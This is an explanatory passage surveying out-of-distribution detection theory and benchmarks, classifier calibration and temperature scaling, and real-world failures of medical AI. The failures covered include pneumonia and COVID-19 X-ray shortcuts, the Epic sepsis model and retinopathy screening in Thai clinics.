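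In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when a detector can approach the lowest possible error as its training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that this is impossible if all combinations are allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may then overlap. In many cases it is impossible even when the two never overlap.

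Suppose that inputs are numbers and the training examples include 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between. An input of 0.5 may be a normal input that happened not to appear in training, or it may be an anomaly. More examples will make the gaps smaller, but some will always remain, and the training data alone cannot be used to determine whether an input in a gap is normal or anomalous.

The problem becomes solvable if anomalies always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar inputs. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. With $\tau = 0.15$, it accepts 0.5, because the training example 0.4 is only 0.1 away. This rule never accepts an anomaly, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

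Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is learnable under this condition. If the familiar data are also confined to a region of limited size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise, the number depends on the data. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data does not guarantee learnability, even if the detector can use as many examples as it needs. Detection is learnable if, in addition to the lack of overlap, either the familiar or the unfamiliar data have a sufficiently smooth density.

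The theory supports the experimental results, in which detectors easily told scenes from CIFAR-10 images but struggled to tell weblogs from newswire. But it gives developers little assurance that a particular system will detect anomalies, because they rarely know how far those anomalies will be from the training data. Covering the region of familiar inputs could also take an impractical number of examples when each input has thousands of dimensions. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

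### OpenOOD

By the early 2020s, researchers had proposed many detection methods but tested them in different ways, so it was hard to tell which worked best. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts more than 30 of them into one program with common tests. The second version, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 40 methods and adds full tests on ImageNet. It also fixes a flaw in the first version, where some classes used as outliers in training also appeared in the test.

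OpenOOD separates near anomalies from far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains objects from other classes, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, OpenOOD groups the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors. The table gives the AUROC for a few of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
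| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis (distance from the features typical of each class) | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (distance from training examples' features) | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (removes many of a late layer's values before scoring) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

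No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best on ImageNet but much worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10, so a developer who chose a method by its CIFAR-10 score could easily choose badly for larger images. Outlier Exposure helped mainly when the test anomalies resembled the outliers used in training. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC for near anomalies from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered it for far ones from 90.1% to 89.0%. These results are less favourable to Outlier Exposure than those in the original paper.

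The best result for near anomalies on ImageNet was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix. Seven years of work had improved on the baseline by about six points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that progress was slow partly because most researchers had designed and tested their methods with far anomalies.

Full-spectrum detection tests whether a detector can tell a new class from a change of style, the distinction that Ahmed and Courville had drawn. The familiar pictures include corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, paintings and toys from ImageNet-R, and photographs from ImageNetV2. A good detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog if the classifier was trained on dogs. Most methods lost more than ten points on this test, and the baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near anomalies. Many detectors evidently respond to a change of style as if it were a new class. Some of these flags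 may still be useful, because the classifier labelled only 54% of this wider set of familiar pictures correctly.

Large pretrained models did better. A classifier built on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in every detection test. CLIP, used without further training, was clearly better on far anomalies but had mixed results on near ones. As with ImageNet-C, it is hard to tell which images are still unfamiliar to models trained on so many. "Natural Adversarial Examples", which introduced ImageNet-O, had warned that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

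### Progress since the first baseline

The maximum softmax probability is still a standard baseline. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results on OpenOOD's five ImageNet tests, including those below. ReAct limits unusually large internal values before computing the score. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features depart from the main patterns in the training data.

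| Test anomalies (AUROC) | Maximum softmax probability | ReAct | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet categories) | 72.1% | 73.0% | 65.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 88.4% | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| Textures | 82.4% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Average of all five tests | 81.6% | 87.2% | 84.4% |

Nearly all of ReAct's average gain came from the easier tests. On iNaturalist, it reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 43.3% to 16.7%. On SSB-hard, its false-alarm rate was 77.6%, slightly worse than the baseline's 74.5%, so catching 95% of those anomalies would mean also flagging about three quarters of the familiar pictures.

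Some newer methods remain close to the original idea. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) starts from the largest logit instead of the largest probability. The two can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as 5, 0 and 0, although the first set has much stronger evidence for its top class. Also using several of the next-largest logits reduced the false-alarm rate on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with the largest logit alone, and by 2.67% compared with other leading methods.

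Good results on these tests may not carry over to specialised uses. ImageNet and CIFAR contain many kinds of object, but images from a medical scanner or a factory camera all look broadly alike. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on the standard benchmarks get worse when the training data come from a single domain like these. Such domains include some of the settings where a missed anomaly would matter most.

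*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the standard families of methods do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. For example, the maximum softmax probability is low for a familiar picture that could be either a cat or a dog, and it can be high for an unfamiliar animal that strongly resembles one known class. Better scores can reduce such mistakes on a given benchmark, but a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may have no internal feature that distinguishes a fox from both.

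## Calibration: whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs as long as it is less confident about them than about familiar ones. Other uses depend on the confidence value itself. If a hospital lets a classifier handle every scan it is about 99% confident about, the staff will expect it to be wrong on roughly one in a hundred of them. That expectation is correct if the classifier is well calibrated.

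A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues were therefore surprised to find, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), that newer and much more accurate networks were poorly calibrated.

### An old network and a deeper one

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that figure. The ResNet classified 72% correctly, but its average confidence was much higher.

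Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's confidence in its answer $f(x)$. Perfect calibration means that

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y \mid s(x)=p\big)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

In words, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value.

A test set is too small to check each confidence value separately, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as all those with confidences between 80% and 90%. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is perfectly calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. LeNet's points followed the diagonal fairly closely, while the ResNet's did not. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may involve only a few pictures.

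### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take 200 invented predictions in three bins:

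| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 24 | 60% | 5 points |
| 60 | 75% | 39 | 65% | 10 points |
| 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5%. Overall, the classifier's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 71.5%, a difference of 9.5 points. The ECE is larger because it uses absolute values, so underconfidence in the first bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in the others.

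On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Networks usually learn by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right label. If a network gives the right label for a training picture a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105. At 99% the loss falls to 0.010, and at 99.9% it falls to 0.001. A network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can therefore still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. A large network has enough parameters to do this for almost every training picture, but it still makes mistakes on new pictures, now with high confidence.

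The training record of a 110-layer ResNet supports this account. Late in training, its loss on test pictures rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The later training made the network more accurate but made its probabilities worse, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have kept training.

Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the decline.

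### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best was also the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits $z$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 5, 2 and 1. At $T=1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Dividing the logits by $T=2$ gives 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The answer is still "cat", because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

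Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. The search takes a fraction of a second.

| Data | Network | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
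| News articles in 20 categories | Word-averaging network | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When fitted on 5,000 validation images, it raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5% and its error rate to 38.8%.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved several properties of temperature scaling that help explain its popularity. Raising the temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities for a given input more spread out, by nearly any reasonable measure. Temperature scaling is also the only correction linear in the logits that never changes an answer, so a more flexible correction must either be nonlinear or risk changing some answers.

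They also showed that the best temperature is unique and easy to find if the classifier gets at least one validation example wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the confidence of every answer approaches 100%. This is dangerous when the validation set is just too small to include a mistake. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

The basic idea goes back at least to 1958, when the statistician D. R. Cox used the same parameter to test whether probabilities for two-class outcomes varied too much or too little. But nobody has fully explained why one number works so well. Mattei and Loureiro point out that even in very simple cases the ideal correction is generally nonlinear.

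### Calibration under distribution shift

Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test examples came from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when the distributions differ. Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy, so users could see that its predictions had become less reliable.

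The study compared an ordinary network and temperature scaling with several methods that combine many predictions. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and averages the results over many repetitions. An ensemble averages ten networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value. The study also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the last layer.

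The shifts included rotated handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics missing from the training data, and advertising data in which random values replaced some entries. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers used 16 of the corruptions designed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE over these 80 conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
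|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration and accuracy got worse for every method as the corruptions grew stronger. Temperature scaling still beat the ordinary network on these images, but it lost much of its benefit under strong corruption. On the advertising data it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

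A fixed temperature corrects only the overconfidence measured on the validation set. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 95% on every clear picture in that set but is right on only 90% of them. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%, matching its accuracy. In thick fog, the classifier's confidence is 85% before scaling and its accuracy is 55%. The same temperature lowers the confidence only to about 78%, still 23 points too high. The right temperature for fog would be about 8.6, but a developer cannot find it from clear pictures.

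*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports a real example in networks that classify linked items. Under one shift, the ECE was 20.3% without scaling and 19.1% with a temperature fitted on the original data. Replacing that temperature with the ideal one for the shifted data reduced the ECE to 2.4%.

Ensembles do not require advance knowledge of the shift. The predictions of separately trained networks are likely to differ more on unfamiliar pictures, and averaging them then lowers the ensemble's confidence. If six of ten networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and the other four give "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is only 58%. Doubling the width of a single network brought no such gain, so the advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Five networks achieved most of the improvement, but they took about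 five times as much computation as one.

Ensembles were the best method overall, but not on every task. Variational inference did best on heavily shifted digits, though it was hard to train on larger problems. Dropout had the lowest ECE on the advertising data. Even ensembles could be badly overconfident. In a test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers the ensemble gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

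Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argued in *Trust Issues* that testing a method on artificial corruptions is not enough to establish whether it is safe for health care. They trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care, leaving out groups of patients such as those with epilepsy or thyroid disorders. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles gave uncertainty estimates that reliably distinguished the excluded groups, except newborns.

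### Newer and larger models

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration might keep getting worse as networks grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, especially vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions.

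Within most model families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, but on strongly corrupted images they were usually better calibrated. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be best on shifted ones, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such reliable connection, but they compared methods of estimating uncertainty rather than model families.

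More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. After temperature scaling, one BiT network had an ECE of 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the network's design mattered more, but they did not isolate which part of the design was responsible.

They also asked whether a user should prefer a more accurate model or a better-calibrated one. One BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than another, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. In a simulation where the user could discard doubtful answers for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the user discarded more than about 70% of the answers.

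Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas earlier models had been overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%.

These models were initially underconfident, and corruption reduced their calibration error because it lowered their accuracy more than their confidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this benefit. At the strongest level of corruption, EVA's ECE was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. A low ECE on shifted data can therefore come from two errors that happen to offset each other. Corruption did not reduce calibration error in every domain. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such models on pictures of skin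 lesions, it increased the error again.

### Problems with the measure

ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the original definition left this choice open, along with how to treat the probabilities of classes other than the top one. Overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel inside a bin that is too wide, while a bin that is too narrow contains so few predictions that chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 80% confidence in a bin, the average gap from chance alone is about 10 points with 10 predictions and about 1 point with 1,000.

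This distortion can change a study's conclusions. Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate BiT models looked either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. Chance gaps tend to be smaller for very accurate models, so many bins favour them. Guo and colleagues had used 15 bins. Minderer and colleagues used 100, but checked that their main results held for other choices.

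Temperature scaling makes calibration error harder to measure because it produces a continuous range of confidences. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) showed that sorting these confidences into bins underestimates the error. Their alternative rescales the confidences, then replaces each one with the average for its bin. The classifier can then output only a few distinct confidences, so researchers can measure the accuracy at each one directly.

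A low ECE also does not mean the confidences are useful. If 70% of patients are healthy, a program that answers "healthy, 70%" for everyone has an ECE of zero but cannot identify any sick patients. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also reported the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. It improves when a program correctly gives sick and healthy patients different probabilities.

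Averages can also hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a program reports 80% confidence for each of 400 patients. It is right for 255 of 300 patients at a large hospital (85%) and for 65 of 100 at a small clinic (65%). Overall, it is right for 320 of 400, or 80%, so the ECE is zero even though the clinic's doctors are relying on a figure that is 15 points too high. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) addresses this problem with multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the calibration error of the worst subgroup, which would be 15 points here. Neither approach protects a subgroup that nobody has defined or that a program cannot identify from the data.

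The usual measure also assumes that every input has one right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when human labellers disagree. If 60% of people see anger in a message and 40% see sarcasm, the best prediction is arguably 60% anger and 40% sarcasm, but fitting a temperature to single labels counts one reading as wrong.

### Recalibration in 2026

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, training a simple classifier on top of each. With simulated cloud at the third of five levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures, temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE under cloud, which was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after. Ensembles of the simple classifiers, not of whole networks, helped a little.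 A more elaborate probabilistic classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

A network's calibration on clear pictures barely predicted its calibration under cloud, with a rank correlation of only 0.07. Minderer and colleagues, who studied everyday photographs and mostly adapted whole networks to the task, found much more encouraging results. Under the heaviest cloud, discarding the least confident 10% of answers did not help, because the networks were often just as confident when they were wrong.

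Methods designed for shifted data can do better. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that ImageNet classifiers can have an ECE above 55% on sketches, and proposes a method that often reduces it to below 15%. Even then, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy can be many times the 1.9% that temperature scaling achieved on ordinary ImageNet photographs in 2017.

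## Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays, and other failures in use

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic programs trained on data from other hospitals' patients and scanners. By 2018 several teams had reported promising results from neural networks that read chest X-rays, but no study had tested such networks on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran this test for pneumonia in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

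### Three hospital systems

They used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a health care network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC, another name for AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

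| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A developer with data from only those two hospitals would have greatly overestimated how well it would do in Indiana. The bottom row also shows a puzzling result, that the network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone.

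The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai collection. Radiologists' reports indicated it in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, and the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

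Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861. Their published figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks the pneumonia image higher about 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half, so the AUC is about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

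So the scores at individual hospitals, rather than the 0.931, measure how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones within a hospital. It scored 0.805 and 0.733 at the two hospitals it was trained on and did no worse in Indiana, at 0.815. Training on both hospitals may have helped in Indiana, although the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

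The difference matters to a clinic. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the joint network raised false alarms on 29% of the healthy images in the combined test set, but on 77% in Indiana and 77% at NIH alone. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* that the original discussion focused on AUC and covered these false alarms only briefly.

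### How a network can recognise a hospital

A network can use the difference in prevalence only if it can detect where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do only that, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, which differs between hospitals, but the network did not need it. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or compression probably affect the whole image.

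The problem can remain even when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand, after the network had already used it.

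### Varying the prevalence

The collections also differed in patient age, severity and labelling, so none of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal rates for men and women. The second column gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

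| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network's AUC, familiar hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the disease, and the network did about equally well at familiar and new hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score at the familiar hospitals rose. The number of images and the total amount of pneumonia had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the link between hospital and disease. The score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, which rules out the possibility that Mount Sinai's cases were just easier to recognise.

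The experiment shows that the shortcut inflated the network's score on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but only suggests that the shortcut also made the network worse elsewhere. Scores in Indiana were lower with unequal rates, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals overlapped.

Developers can train a network to ignore a misleading cue, but only if they know what the cue is. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) did this for the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Sicker patients are often X-rayed with portable machines, which usually take the picture from the front, so the direction often indicates how ill a patient is, but the relationship varies between hospitals. The researchers trained a second network to predict the direction from the first network's pneumonia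 score, and trained the first to produce scores from which the second could not predict it. This improved the first network's results at an outside hospital, even though the training used none of that hospital's data.

### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. This made shortcuts almost unavoidable, because any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19. Their network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

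A network trained on the Valencia images failed in much the same way on the first collection. The Valencia images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, but they belonged to separate collections from different periods. Simpler networks did not generalise better. Counting only the images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 as positive did not help either, so a mismatch in what the labels meant was not the main cause.

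To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. Such maps can only suggest a cause, so the researchers tested it with an approach adapted from the testing of language models. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without:

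- The network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient rose by a factor of about a million.
- The odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280.

Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold.

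DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. If men are more likely than women to have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will look accurate at both. They found that networks could recognise sex at new hospitals, and that some differences in patients' position were common to both collections. They conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because they showed that such shortcuts were available at the new hospitals but did not measure how much the shortcuts contributed to performance there.

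Networks for CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles, had similar problems. Horry and colleagues cite one whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when tested on another collection of scans. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. Better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and healthy patients. It found them only in the collection that computer scientists had assembled. Medical professionals had curated the other three.

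### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

The failures described so far happened in researchers' tests that didn't affect patient care, but hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outsiders evaluated it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

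Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts would have been most useful for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of these patients.

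The change of hospital only partly explains the discrepancy. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes it to two choices Epic made in development. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with less clinical value.

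The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders predict a sepsis diagnosis well because they usually mean that a doctor already suspects an infection, so they give the doctor no new information. A model that relies on this shortcut would still score well in a test on familiar data.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

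| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases too early to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But a score of 30 out of 100 would be well above the threshold in Michigan and below it at Emory, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The researchers excluded the patients in the last column from the AUCs because they developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the scores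 unreliable at that stage.

False alarms remained common. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Clinicians saw the alerts during the study and may have ordered more tests as a result, which could have made the model look more accurate, although the overall rate of sepsis did not change. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

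### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had a different problem. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to specialists, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's network was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics using the system.

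The system was trained on high-quality images and rejected those that were not clear enough. In busy clinics with poor lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of images, as *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, so one clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

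By the standards of out-of-distribution detection, the system correctly declined to diagnose images unlike those it had learned from. But benchmarks count a correct flag as a success and don't measure what happens next. In the clinics, each flag could mean that a patient had to miss a day's work and make a journey. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team later changed the procedure so that an eye specialist reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

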